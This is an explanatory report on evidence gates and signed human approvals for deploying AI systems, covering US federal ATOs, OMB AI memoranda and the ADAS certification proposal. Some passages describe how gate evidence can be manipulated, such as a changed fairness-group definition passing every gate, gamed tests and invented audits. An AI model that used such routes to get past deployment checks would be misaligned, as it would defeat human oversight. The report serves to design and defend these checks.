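# Evidence gates for authorising the deployment of AI systems: what they require, when approvals expire and who signs

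## How an evidence gate reaches a decision

An evidence gate is a step in a release process that blocks the deployment of an AI system unless the organisation holds the required evidence about that system and a valid approval. The idea predates the current wave of AI. A US federal information system needs an authorisation to operate from a named official before it goes into service, and software teams have long used automated checks to stop faulty builds from reaching customers. AI systems are harder to gate because testers can only sample their behaviour, and because a supplier can replace the model underneath a product without the product's owner changing anything.

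The evidence bundle is the fixed, identifiable set of test results, reports and records on which one deployment decision rests. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for licensing high-risk AI, defines its bundle as append-only, so people can add records but nobody can quietly replace one after the decision. A bundle concerns a configured system, meaning a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and place of use. An authorisation is permission to deploy a stated system for a stated use, given by someone with the authority to accept the risk. That person's decision goes into a human authorisation manifest, a signed record of who approved what, on which evidence, under which conditions and until when.

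In the simple model used here, a gate has three possible outcomes: authorised, not authorised and expired. These are an aid to explanation, as no published scheme seems to use exactly these three. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) has the closest vocabulary, with terms that include authorised, unauthorised and expired. However, its scheme is for checking what an AI agent did and which machine it ran on, and it uses "expired" to describe stale proof about the machine.

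### Measurement, requirement, acceptance

In an invented example, a water company wants to deploy a chat assistant that answers billing questions and can issue refunds of up to £50. The company counts a refund as a failure if it breaks company policy.

The decision depends on what the tests measured, whether the results meet the requirement, and who accepts the remaining risk. Engineers ran 300 test conversations and found no forbidden refunds. Before testing, the company had decided that the evidence must put the failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, and 300 runs without a failure are just enough to show this (the arithmetic comes below). If customers make 2,000 refund requests a month, a rate just under 1% still allows about 20 wrong refunds, costing up to £1,000. Somebody has to accept that risk on the company's behalf.

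Software can answer the first two questions once people have chosen the tests and the threshold, but testing cannot answer the last one. People often mistake passed tests for permission to deploy. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents may change, warns against releasing software on the basis of passed tests alone, because a live system must also meet the organisation's own requirements and comply with its lines of authority.

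Some governance documents already assign evaluation and approval to different people. *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), makes a principal technologist accountable for the evaluation plan and the senior responsible owner accountable for the decision to go live. It also sets a minimum task accuracy of 95% for services in its highest risk tier.

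### The procedure

The gate runs five checks, in this order:

1. The bundle is complete: every required item is there and readable.
2. The bundle matches the exact version of the configured system that is about to go live, and the place where it will run.
3. The results meet the thresholds.
4. A manifest exists for this bundle, with the signature of someone entitled to accept this risk.
5. The approval is still in date.

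If any of the first four checks fails, the outcome is "not authorised". If only the fifth fails, the outcome is "expired". If all five pass, the outcome is "authorised". The gate fails closed, meaning that anything missing or unreadable counts as a failed check.

*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyaya and Nallab, 2026) describes a gate that counts a test record as valid only if it meets six conditions. An executor (the program or team that runs the check) must have signed the record with a key authorised for that check. The rules of the check must be current, the deployment context must match, and so must the recorded versions of everything the check depends on. The record must also be recent enough, and the result must be a pass. The gate then returns "release" or "hold", with a reason for every unmet requirement.

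Nine manipulations were tried on the full gate and on two weaker designs. A gate that approved release whenever all the scheduled jobs passed stopped one of the nine. A gate that only checked for signed, passing records under the current policy stopped three. It let through fairness results for an old dataset, evidence from a different deployment, and a robustness result that the model team had signed for itself. The full gate stopped eight. The ninth, which changed the definition of the groups in a fairness test, got past all three designs. The full gate missed it because version matching only covers listed inputs, and that definition wasn't listed.

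The signatures in that experiment certify measurements, but check 4 needs a person's signature that covers only this bundle. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) describes a design from a neighbouring field, the reporting of software flaws that AI systems find. The design ties each human approval to a fingerprint of the evidence, an intended audience and an expiry. A material change to the evidence or the list of recipients voids the approval.

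"Not authorised" and "expired" both keep the system out of service, but they call for different work. If staff see the same status for both, they will sooner or later mistake a real failure for an overdue renewal. "Not authorised" means that something is wrong or missing, so the team has to fix the system, complete the case for it, or accept that someone with authority has refused. "Expired" means that the evidence and signature were sufficient until a set date passed. There is no sign of a fault, and the team has to renew the evidence and ask again. Sokolov makes a similar distinction for machines. He calls a measurement that contradicts the expected value "contested" and reserves "expired" for evidence too old to trust as current, even if it once matched.

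### A 90-day approval

On day 0, the water company's bundle is complete, matches the assistant and meets the thresholds. The director of customer services, who may accept this level of risk under company policy, signs a manifest that runs to day 90. The gate returns "authorised".

On day 40 the model's supplier releases an update. The new version fails check 2 because the 300 conversations tested the old one. This is invalidation by change, so the outcome for the updated assistant is "not authorised", even though the approval has 50 days left. The assistant may not need fixing, and the engineers may only need to run the tests again and bring the director a new bundle. This is why a gate should report the failed check along with the outcome. CDDO presumes that a service pauses after a supplier update until the team has revalidated it. The water company can still run the old version, so it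 switches back, and the original approval continues.

On day 91, the gate returns "expired" even though the old version is still running and nobody has complained about it. Putting a later date in the old manifest would defeat the purpose of the expiry, because the director would be vouching for evidence that nobody had looked at for three months.

So the engineers run a new set of tests, and by day 95 they have a new bundle that passes all of them. The director is on leave and has not signed. The engineers cannot sign in her place, so the outcome is "not authorised" until she, or someone else entitled to accept the risk, decides.

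### What 300 clean runs support

If the assistant's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.99%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound. At any higher failure rate, 300 runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a 1% limit needs at least 299 clean runs, so 300 is only one more than the minimum.

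Now suppose one run fails. The observed failure rate is only 0.33%, but the upper bound comes from solving (1 − p)^300 + 300p(1 − p)^299 = 0.05, which gives about 1.6%, above the company's 1% limit.

An assistant may be within the limit even if the test does not establish this. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that report their own confidence, sorts results into kept, broken and undetermined. It calls a limit broken only when the lower end of the interval lies above it. By that rule, one failure in 300 is undetermined. The audit uses a two-sided interval, and with no failures in 300 its upper end is about 1.2%, which is above the limit, so even that result would be undetermined. Because the type of interval can change the verdict, a team has to choose it before seeing the results.

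The number of runs also has to be fixed in advance. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 300 runs with no failures, or 473 with at most one, so a team that sees one failure in 300 runs will be tempted to add 173 more. If it adds them only after a failure, a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% will pass about 7.5% of the time, compared with roughly 5% under either plan alone. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), a study of a small model working under an outside acceptance check, avoided this by sealing its decision rule in advance.

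A strict test on a small sample also rejects some good systems. An assistant that fails once in a thousand runs, a tenth of the permitted rate, would still fail at least once in 300 runs about a quarter of the time.

The exact calculation matters most when failures are few. The textbook error bar, which relies on a normal approximation, has zero width when there are no failures, even though 300 clean runs don't prove that a system never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these error bars are usually far too narrow on small benchmarks. NIST, the US standards institute, describes exact binomial limits for such cases.

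All of this assumes that every run has the same chance of failing, that the runs are independent, and that the scorer catches every failure. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If the engineers wrote 30 scenarios and made ten variants of each, the variants will tend to pass or fail together. Kaur gives the standard correction as a rough guide. With groups of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective sample size is the number of runs divided by 1.9, so 300 runs count as roughly 158 and the bound rises to about 1.9%. If the scorer misses half the forbidden refunds, a bound of 0.99% on the failures it finds allows a true failure rate of nearly 2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to handling reports of harm, advises medical reviewers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a count of zero.

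The bound also doesn't cover conditions that nobody tested. If all 300 conversations were in English and concerned a single account holder, the result puts no limit on failures in Polish or with joint accounts. Kaur gives an extreme case in which failures could cluster in conditions that almost never occur in the tests but occur nearly all the time in real use. The system would then pass the tests but fail constantly once deployed. More runs of the same kind would not help. The company needs to test the missing conditions, have a reason to think that the assistant behaves the same way in them, or exclude them from the authorisation.

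### Why approvals lapse

The simplest reason for an end date is that systems change. The version check should catch these changes but often doesn't. Mukhopadhyaya and Nallab replayed 38,083 saved changes from 714 public data pipelines that reuse earlier results when their listed inputs stay the same. In 3.3% of the changes, the pipeline would have reused a result even though the code or settings behind it had changed, and 31% of the pipelines had this problem at least once. If every renewal includes fresh tests, an end date limits how long such an error can last.

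Test results can also go out of date when the model stays the same but its circumstances change. The water company might rewrite its refund policy, or customers might discover a phrase that persuades the assistant to pay. The old results are still accurate for the earlier conversations, but they no longer describe current ones. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report v2*, from a UK programme on AI medical devices, concludes that controlled testing alone does not represent real-world performance well enough, and recommends designing the monitoring from the outset.

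Test results can also become stale when people improve their tests or find errors in them, even if the model stays the same. The assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, publishes the pipeline behind its model for valuing homes. In January 2024, as Mukhopadhyaya and Nallab recount, its maintainers corrected a line in the evaluation script that capped estimated values at 1 instead of setting 1 as the minimum, just before the script computed measures of how evenly the office assesses homes. The pipeline did not list the script among its inputs, so it would have kept reusing the old results, and a gate that checked only the listed inputs would have accepted them.

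However, a rule that reruns everything at each renewal gives up the saving from reusing results according to listed inputs, which avoided 83.4% of the computing steps in the same replay. Renewals also take human attention, which auditors who follow others' practice worry about too little, perhaps because it is harder to count. A 90-day term means about four signatures a year for each system, so an official responsible for 30 systems signs roughly every second working day. The hundredth renewal probably gets less care than the first, though this is a guess and not a measured effect, and the gate could not detect the difference. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft specification for signed human approvals, concedes that verifying a receipt offline does not establish that the signer understood what they were approving.

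## US federal authorisation to operate: a named official and an end date

US federal agencies have long had a named official approve their computer systems until a set end date, so they have some experience with renewals. The binding policy is Circular A-130, *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource*, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The circular requires agencies to follow the procedure in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), known as SP 800-37.

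The senior federal official who grants a system's authorisation to operate, or ATO, must explicitly accept the risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the country. The rules cover information systems in general, so a system built around an AI model also needs an ATO. National security systems follow separate rules.

### The authorisation package

The evidence bundle in this regime is the authorisation package, which has four standard parts:

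- An executive summary sets out the main risks.
- The security and privacy plans list the requirements and the safeguards, or "controls", that meet them.
- The assessment reports record whether the controls are in place, work as intended and produce the desired result.
- The plan of action and milestones lists the weaknesses that remain, with the resources and dates for fixing them.

The authorising official can ask for more, such as a contingency plan or an analysis of suppliers. The system's owner puts the package together, and a control assessor does the testing. The official also decides how independent the assessor must be, within the limits of law and policy. The official can therefore insist on outside testers, but also has some room to accept less independent ones to save time.

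The plan of action makes this gate looser than the water company's, where a single result over the threshold blocked the release. NIST sets no overall pass mark, and an official may authorise a system with known weaknesses if there is a plan to fix them or a good reason to accept them. Each agency sets its own risk tolerance, so two agencies could read the same package and decide differently. That is defensible, because an agency that pays pensions may do more harm by switching a system off than by running it with a known flaw for another month. But an outsider learns less from an ATO than they would from a published threshold.

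A clean assessment establishes only that the controls work. Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI model to sort disability claims. The package could show that only authorised staff can open a claim, that the logs are complete and that the agency encrypts its data, even if the model missorts one claim in five. The assessors could meet every requirement of the security plan without measuring that error rate.

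### The official's decision

The decision is made by a senior official or executive, whom NIST calls the authorising official. This person usually controls the system's budget or is responsible for the work the system supports, and nobody else in the agency can accept the risk. The authorising official consults the agency's senior official for risk management before deciding. If the system handles personal information, the agency's senior privacy official reviews the authorisation package first. Under OMB policy, any disagreement between the privacy official and the authorising official goes to the head of the agency.

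Four decisions are possible:

| Decision | What it does |
|---|---|
| Authorisation to operate | Lets a system run for a set period, under stated conditions |
| Common control authorisation | Approves a safeguard that several systems share, such as a building's physical security |
| Authorisation to use | Lets one agency rely on another's package for a shared system or cloud service |
| Denial of authorisation | Keeps a new system out of service, or halts one that is already running |

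An official who is not ready to grant full authorisation can still grant a limited one. The system might run only for the length of a live test, with few users, restricted hours or extra logging. The official denies authorisation when the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately.

The official can also withdraw an approval early for a breach of policy or of the approval's conditions. NIST calls this rescission and treats it as a special case of denial. An agency that stops monitoring a system properly can lose its authorisation, even if nothing has gone wrong with the system.

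An authorising official may appoint a representative to coordinate the process and carry out most of its tasks, but the representative cannot make the authorisation decision or sign the authorisation document. Contractors may build the system, run it and test its controls, but they cannot be the authorising official, because NIST classes the role as an inherent function of the US government and OMB reserves it for federal personnel. The rule also makes practical sense, because a contractor whose payment depends on the launch has a reason to find the risk acceptable and cannot answer to the public for the agency's work.

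NIST encourages agencies to assemble authorisation packages with automated tools, and mentions that a tool may convey the conditions of approval "as part of an automated authorization decision". That phrase is hard to reconcile with the rule that the authorising official must explicitly understand and accept the risk. The most sensible reading is that a tool can collect the evidence, issue alerts and deliver the decision, but a person has to make it. Tools may also cover only part of a control, or none of it, and people have to assess the rest by hand.

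The approval is tied to the official who signed it, so a change of official calls for a new signature. The successor reads the package and the current decision, and signs a new document if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, the successor can start a fresh review or set new conditions for the existing approval. Under either document, the successor cannot extend the old approval beyond its original end date.

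### Termination dates and what can replace them

The official sets an authorisation termination date for each ordinary ATO and can change it at any time if concern about the system grows. The authorisation expires on that date, and the system then needs a new one.

The traditional interval between authorisations was three years. Tenable's *CA 6*, a security vendor's copy of an older NIST control, still refers to three-year reauthorisation requirements and adds that continuous monitoring can satisfy them without a separate review. OMB now sets no interval and requires agencies to reauthorise systems as needed, in response to dates or events, according to their risk tolerance. An agency can therefore authorise a frequently changing system for six months and a stable one for several years, but there is no longer a default deadline to make a reluctant agency review its systems.

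Events can force a review before the end date. Each agency writes its own list of triggers. NIST suggests including new information about threats, a rise in the number of weaknesses found, a new use for the system, changes in the supply chain and a change of authorising official. A significant change to the system, meaning one likely to have a substantive effect on security or privacy, can also be a trigger. A new operating system might count, but a routine patch probably would not. After a significant change, the assessors retest only the controls it affects and reuse the earlier results for the others.

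This leaves more to judgement than the UK CDDO's presumption that a service pauses after a supplier's update. A US agency first decides whether the change matters, and NIST expects agencies to handle most changes through monitoring, without a new authorisation. This is reasonable for ordinary software but riskier for an AI model, because a new version could sort claims very differently while every security control works as before. NIST also warns that changes by external providers can be hard to detect, so the agency may not know that the model has changed.

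Agencies can also do without the termination date, under what is called "ongoing authorisation". OMB memorandum M-14-03 told NIST to write criteria for this, and NIST responded with *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization*. Under the current criteria, in SP 800-37, the system must already have an initial authorisation based on a complete review from scratch, and the agency must have a monitoring programme that checks the controls as rigorously and as often as its strategy requires.

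A system that meets the conditions switches to the new arrangement only when the authorising official accepts responsibility for it and signs a new decision, which removes the old termination date. Until then, OMB requires the agency to enforce that date. For moderate- and high-impact systems, the people who produce and analyse the monitoring information must also meet the agency's standard of independence. NIST considers the switch impractical where a substantial part of the monitoring is still manual, and suggests that agencies start with low-impact systems.

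Ongoing authorisation replaces the end date with a schedule of reviews. At each review, the official looks at the latest information and accepts the risk again, calls for measures to reduce it, or denies the authorisation. Certain events trigger extra reviews. This should keep the evidence more current than a three-year cycle does, and it avoids the rush to rebuild the whole package before a deadline.

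The drawback of ongoing authorisation is that it has no termination date, so the approval does not expire if the official does nothing. If a review is missed, the system keeps running unless the agency has written its own rule to stop it. A breakdown in monitoring is a ground for rescission, but somebody has to notice the breakdown and sign the rescission. In the terms of the simple model, the arrangement no longer fails closed. An agency could fix this by making the approval lapse when a review is, say, 30 days overdue.

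### Systems that ran after their approvals expired

A termination date is only useful if someone is prepared to enforce it, and nobody was at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the records of federal employees. Its inspector general reported in *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* that OPM had failed to complete authorisations on time for 11 of the 21 systems due that year, and that all 11 were still running without a valid authorisation. Two of the 11 were support systems that hosted more than 65% of the systems OPM operated itself, so a weakness in either could spread well beyond it.

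The inspector general recommended that OPM's director consider shutting down the systems that lacked a valid authorisation, but OPM kept them running. In April 2015, OPM's chief information officer extended every authorisation that had expired or was due to expire by the end of September 2016. The water company had to avoid this shortcut of putting a later date on an old approval.

Two months later, OPM disclosed that intruders had stolen the personnel records of about four million current and former federal employees. OPM can fairly be criticised for putting off the reviews most likely to show its leaders how weak their systems were. Renewing the authorisations might not have prevented the theft, though, because a system with a current ATO can still have serious security holes.

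The case is more than ten years old and concerns one badly run agency, so it doesn't show how many federal systems have lapsed approvals today. But officials still face the same pressure. Switching off a pension or background-check system on the day its ATO expires causes immediate and visible harm, while the harm from running it for another month is uncertain. Most officials will choose the extra month, and then perhaps another. The end date is much weaker than the paperwork suggests if an agency, unlike the water company, has no older version to switch back to.

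### Cloud services and FedRAMP 20x

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration runs, reviews a cloud service once so that many agencies can use the results instead of each assessing it from scratch. NIST lets an agency treat a FedRAMP authorisation as the basis for its own authorisation to use the service.

The agency's own official still has to read the package and accept the risk to the agency's information. The official considers how old the results are, how far the agency's setting differs from the one the assessors tested, and how sensitive the information is. An authorisation to use needs no termination date and lasts as long as the agency accepts the risk and the provider's authorisation still meets the federal requirements. The agency therefore depends heavily on the provider to report significant changes.

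FedRAMP 20x, which the General Services Administration launched in March 2025, aims to replace much of the written description in these packages with evidence that software can collect and check. In its first pilot, providers reported against a set of "Key Security Indicators" and supplied machine-readable evidence. One indicator covered whether a service enforces phishing-resistant login methods. This check suits automation because a program can test every account, list the exceptions and repeat the test the next day, whereas a written description of the login policy can soon be out of date.

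People still made the decisions in that pilot. Independent assessors examined whether the provider's checks supported its claims, FedRAMP staff decided whether to authorise the service, and an agency that wanted to use it still needed its own official to accept the risk. The indicators have the same main limitation as the ordinary package. They describe the security of a cloud service, so a claims-sorting model could run on a service that meets every indicator and still sort claims badly.

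### High-impact AI under M-25-21

OMB addressed part of that gap in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. M-25-21 applies to the functions of a system that rely on AI and leaves the general rules for information systems in place. The benefits agency therefore needs an ATO for the whole system and must also meet M-25-21's requirements for the model that sorts the claims.

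The stricter duties apply only to "high-impact" AI. ML Strategies (2025), a consultancy, describes these systems as those whose output is the basis for decisions about matters such as civil rights, privacy, health and safety, or access to housing, credit, employment and government programmes. The claims sorter would almost certainly qualify if staff relied on its output to decide who receives benefits.

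Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its likely impact and monitor it in use. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a law firm's summary, they must also train the staff who oversee it, make sure people can intervene, and offer a remedy or an appeal to anyone affected by its decisions. For the claims sorter, the testing duty is the important addition because the agency must now find out how often it puts a claim in the wrong pile, though a person still has to decide whether an error rate of one in five is acceptable.

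The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) says that accountability for AI will mirror the existing process for government IT, without new layers of approval. OMB also wants agency heads to be able to delegate accepting risk to appropriate officials throughout the agency, to speed up decisions. This is compatible with the ATO rule, which lets an agency choose its authorising official but doesn't let that official delegate the decision. A more junior official may know the system better, but may also find it harder to refuse a project that the agency's leaders have already announced.

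An agency's Chief AI Officer may waive one or more of the minimum practices, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. The agency must keep a central record of its waivers, report them to OMB and release them publicly. Hunton adds that it must publish a justification. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* traces the waiver process to the 2024 memorandum and identifies the explicit duty to publish as new. Under the 2024 memorandum, the Chief AI Officer had to find in writing that meeting a requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer also had to reassess the waiver if the conditions of use changed significantly.

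The choice of official is questionable because OMB expects the Chief AI Officer to "champion their agency's AI goals", so the person who can waive a safeguard also has the job of getting AI into use. The agency decides on waivers itself and reports them to OMB, which leaves publication as the main outside check. That check works only if the justification is specific enough for someone to dispute, and "testing would delay an important service" would be too vague.

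When high-impact AI does not perform at an appropriate level, the agency must have a plan to stop using it until it complies again. If the agency cannot reduce the risk properly, it must stop using the AI permanently. Both duties depend on performance rather than a date, so they work only if monitoring detects the decline. Stopping also raises OPM's problem, because a benefits agency that has reassigned its claims staff may have nobody left to sort claims by hand, so a plan to discontinue the AI has to include a replacement.

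The deadline for existing systems has passed, although sources differ slightly on the date. Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* says agencies had 365 days from the memorandum's issue on 3 April 2025 to document their compliance, while Brookings gives the deadline as 15 April 2026.

OMB has since added requirements for buying AI. GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that a later memorandum directs agencies to obtain documents from vendors describing how they trained a model, how they reduce its risks and how it scored on tests of accuracy and bias. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and the guidance expires after two years. A vendor's scores are useful to an authorising official, but they measure performance on the vendor's tests and don't establish the agency's claims. The White House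 list of OMB memoranda for February to June 2026 contains no title about agencies' use of AI, so OMB seems not to have replaced M-25-21 in those months.

In a footnote in M-25-21, OMB also says that agencies should update their processes for authorising and monitoring information systems, where necessary, to suit AI better, but it does not say how. An agency could start by adding a supplier's change of model to its list of trigger events, which SP 800-37 already allows, and by requiring the supplier to announce the change in advance.

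## The AI Deployment Authorisation Score: a machine-readable licence

A federal authorising official judges a package without an overall pass mark. The AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS) would replace much of that judgement with numbers. Daniel Djan Saparning, an AI systems engineer, proposed it in January 2026 in the preprint *AI Deployment Authorisation*. ADAS would give a system five scores, compare them with a regulator's thresholds and issue a signed certificate that other organisations' software could check.

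Saparning argues that existing tools describe AI systems but don't authorise or prohibit their deployment. A company can follow NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which sets no thresholds, and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital. An audit usually ends in a report with no legal force. He overstates the problem when he says that no formal authorisation for deploying AI exists, because the federal ATO is one. But an ATO mainly covers security and privacy, and private hospitals and banks don't need one.

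### From evidence to certificate

ADAS defines a deployment by six elements: the model, its data, the actions it can take, the role of humans, the technical controls and the intended use. There is no separate element for prompts, so a regulator would have to decide whether a rewritten prompt creates a new deployment. Each assessment covers one jurisdiction and one domain, such as healthcare in the EU, so the same software could pass in one country and fail in another.

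The applicant first assembles the evidence bundle, which might contain red-team findings (from deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), records of where the data came from, security attestations, monitoring plans and legal declarations. Each item has a timestamp and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The bundle also has its own hash.

Before scoring, a sufficiency check confirms that the bundle contains at least the minimum quantity of every required type of evidence, that the hashes are correct and that the items are consistent with each other. If something is missing or invalid, ADAS either denies the application or sends it to a human reviewer, depending on the policy. Each of the five scores runs from 0 to 100 and has a confidence interval.

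| Score | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Risk | The expected probability and severity of harm to people, infrastructure or the public |
| Alignment | How well the system's behaviour fits human goals, professional norms and regulation |
| Externality | The size of the effects on third parties, such as discrimination and lost jobs |
| Control | The reliability of human override, shutdown and other ways to intervene |
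| Auditability | The completeness and integrity of logs and data records |

In high-risk settings, ADAS approves a deployment only if each of the five scores reaches its own threshold. The accompanying text makes this clear, but the formula given for the rule, min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ, doesn't quite work. The letters stand for the five scores and τ for the thresholds, so it compares only the lowest score with a whole set of thresholds. Where human safety, critical infrastructure or national security is at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also exceed the threshold.

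The possible outcomes are approval, conditional approval and denial. Conditions might include extra logging, a mandatory human veto or an earlier reassessment. The formula produces only approvals and denials, so it's unclear which scores would lead to conditional approval. If a system could be conditionally approved after narrowly missing a threshold, the thresholds would be less strict than they appear. Saparning also wants software to be able to verify the conditions. That is realistic for logging, but software can't verify that the person with the veto is paying attention.

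ADAS then stores the policy version, the deployment description, the list of evidence, the test results, the scores and the decision in an audit package, along with their hashes. An approved system also gets a signed certificate that states what the system may do, under which policy version and on what conditions. The certificate also contains the hash of the audit package, an expiry date and a revocation status.

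Only the certificate therefore expires. After that date, the audit package still records that the system was approved under ADAS. This keeps the historical record accurate, but a hospital's software has to check the date as well as the outcome. ADAS doesn't specify how long a certificate should last or what renewal would involve.

A certificate can also end early because of a serious incident, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, a change that takes the system beyond its approved scope, or new thresholds. A downloaded copy won't show that the certificate has been revoked, so ADAS would publish revocations in a public log. By raising one threshold, a regulator could end hundreds of approvals in a day, including some for systems that hospitals can't easily switch off, and ADAS has no transition period.

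### Two worked decisions

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI system to prioritise patients in its emergency department, and the regulator requires at least 70 on each of the five scores. Assume higher is better on every measure, including risk. *AI Deployment Authorisation* contains no threshold values or scoring formulas, so the 70 is invented.

The system scores 92 for risk, 94 for alignment, 88 for externality, 58 for control and 93 for auditability. Its average is 85, but ADAS denies it because its control score is 12 points below the minimum of 70. A mediocre system that scored 71 for everything would meet the basic rule. Denying the first system makes sense for a hospital, because accurate software isn't enough if nurses can't overrule it when it goes wrong.

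ADAS allows other rules in other settings. Low-risk administrative systems may use a weighted average, and with equal weights the first system would pass easily. For national security, a policy may use a lexicographic rule that puts control and auditability ahead of everything else. But a lexicographic order ranks several options, and the proposal doesn't explain how it would produce a yes or no for one system.

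The hospital now rebuilds the override and tests it in ten drills. Staff take over in time in all ten, so the control score rises to 100 if it is the percentage of successful drills. The exact two-sided 95% confidence interval for ten successes in ten drills is 69 to 100. Srivastava (2026) calculates the same lower bound in *R-BED*, a framework for evaluating AI systems. Because the lower bound is below 70, the system fails the stricter rule for human safety.

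One more successful drill would raise the lower bound to about 71.5, enough for the control score to pass. The score would also pass with a one-sided 95% bound, which is about 74 for ten drills, but ADAS specifies neither the confidence level nor the type of interval.

The stricter rule is still a good idea because it gives applicants a reason to test more, but five lower bounds will turn away more good systems than one would. If the results are independent, a system with a 90% chance of clearing each bound has only a 59% chance of clearing all five. The rule works well for scores based on drills, because drills are a sample and the usual statistics apply. It works less well for a system's future effect on jobs, which nobody can sample, and an interval around a panel's estimate would mostly show how much the panel disagreed.

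### What a score of 70 would mean

ADAS defines risk as expected harm and externality as the size of third-party effects. Taken literally, these definitions give more dangerous systems higher scores on both, and the rule favours high scores. Saparning surely means a high score to indicate low risk, because he describes incidents and model updates degrading a system's risk score until it falls below the threshold. But he never states that the scale is inverted, so although a human reader can guess it, software would apply the definitions as written.

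Subtracting the harm score from 100 wouldn't be enough, because expected harm has no natural maximum. Somebody would still have to decide how much harm earns a zero, and how one death compares with a thousand patients who wait too long. The externality score is harder still, because it combines discrimination, lost jobs and geopolitical effects. A system that discriminates could offset that by having little effect on employment. ADAS avoids a single overall score because strength in one area would hide weakness in another. The same thing can happen within each of its five scores, whereas Srivastava forms no scores.

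The thresholds are just as hard to justify. ADAS lets each jurisdiction set them to reflect the risk its laws tolerate. It matches the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight to the control score, for example, but a regulator can't derive from a general duty of oversight whether the pass mark should be 60 or 90. The water company, by contrast, could explain that its 1% limit meant about 20 wrong refunds a month. In the hospital example, a pass mark of 70 accepts an override that fails in three emergencies out of ten. A regulator would have to choose the scoring formula and the threshold together, and defend both in public.

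Saparning expects companies to game the tests. One of his remedies is to let regulators tighten the thresholds without the vendor's cooperation. But a system tuned to the test may meet the tighter thresholds too, so the regulator would need a different test.

A machine-readable format can be useful even without a pass mark. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes machine-readable "nutrition labels" for AI risk. A hospital could use these labels to compare products and still make its own decision.

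### Who could issue a certificate

ADAS doesn't specify who its certifying authority would be. The listed contents of a certificate don't include the name of a person who accepted the risk, so it has no equivalent of the water company director's signature or the federal authorising official's. Approval follows by rule if the scores clear the thresholds, so whoever sets the thresholds in effect accepts the residual risk in advance for every system that clears them. That official should be named and should know roughly how many systems the policy will cover.

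ADAS calls its certificate a licence to operate and says that nobody may legally operate a system that is denied one. Only a law can give the certificate that force, and the law would have to provide for an issuer, as EU law does for its own certificates. Saparning hopes to start with insurers, who would require certificates in 2026 and 2027 for hospitals, power grids, ports, autonomous vehicles and financial clearing. Regulators would write the thresholds into their rules by 2029, and countries would later recognise each other's certificates. He names no insurer or regulator that has agreed to any of this.

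Insurers have leverage, because a hospital would struggle to run a system that its liability policy excludes. But they normally price risks from records of past losses, and no such records exist for ADAS scores. The plan would also let insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators each terminate an authorisation, and it includes no appeal, so a hospital could lose its certificate in a dispute over premiums.

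The issuer's incentives are also a worry. *AI Deployment Authorisation* predicts "economic rents" from certification, meaning profits from controlling something everyone needs. It cites Boeing's control over certification work with the US aviation regulator as an example of a strong market position. Many people have regarded that arrangement as a warning since the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. An issuer that earns a fee for each certificate has a reason to keep applicants happy, so a regulator would at least need to ensure that the fee doesn't depend on the result.

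### What hashing proves

A hash can prove that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed. If the hospital edits a drill report after approval, the new hash won't match the one in the audit package, and anyone with both hashes can see the difference. This stops an organisation from quietly improving its evidence after an accident.

A company that invents an audit and then hashes it will get a match, so checking the hash would not expose the fake, although Saparning says it would. The sufficiency check, which he relies on to prevent selective disclosure, would detect a missing red-team report, but not that a company had commissioned five reports and submitted only the most favourable.

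A digital signature also proves whose key signed the file. ADAS would use signatures so that neither the certifying authority nor the operator could later deny the conditions of an approval. For that to work, the operator would have to sign too, because a signature binds only the signer.

The public log has limits too. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) set out an internet standard for logs of signed statements. They acknowledge that a log makes issuers accountable but can't prevent them from being dishonest. They also warn that a signature may still verify after the information behind it proves unreliable. An ADAS certificate based on bad evidence would therefore look valid until it expired or somebody noticed the problem and revoked it.

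*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a stronger defence against invented results. The model, test code and dataset go into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove what software it ran. The tests run there, and the results go into a public registry with that proof attached. The researchers built a prototype and ran typical audit benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. With this method, a company couldn't make up a benchmark score, but it could still choose an easy benchmark. The method also covers only tests that run inside the computer, so a regulator would still have to trust whoever wrote up the hospital's override drills.

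### The missing validation

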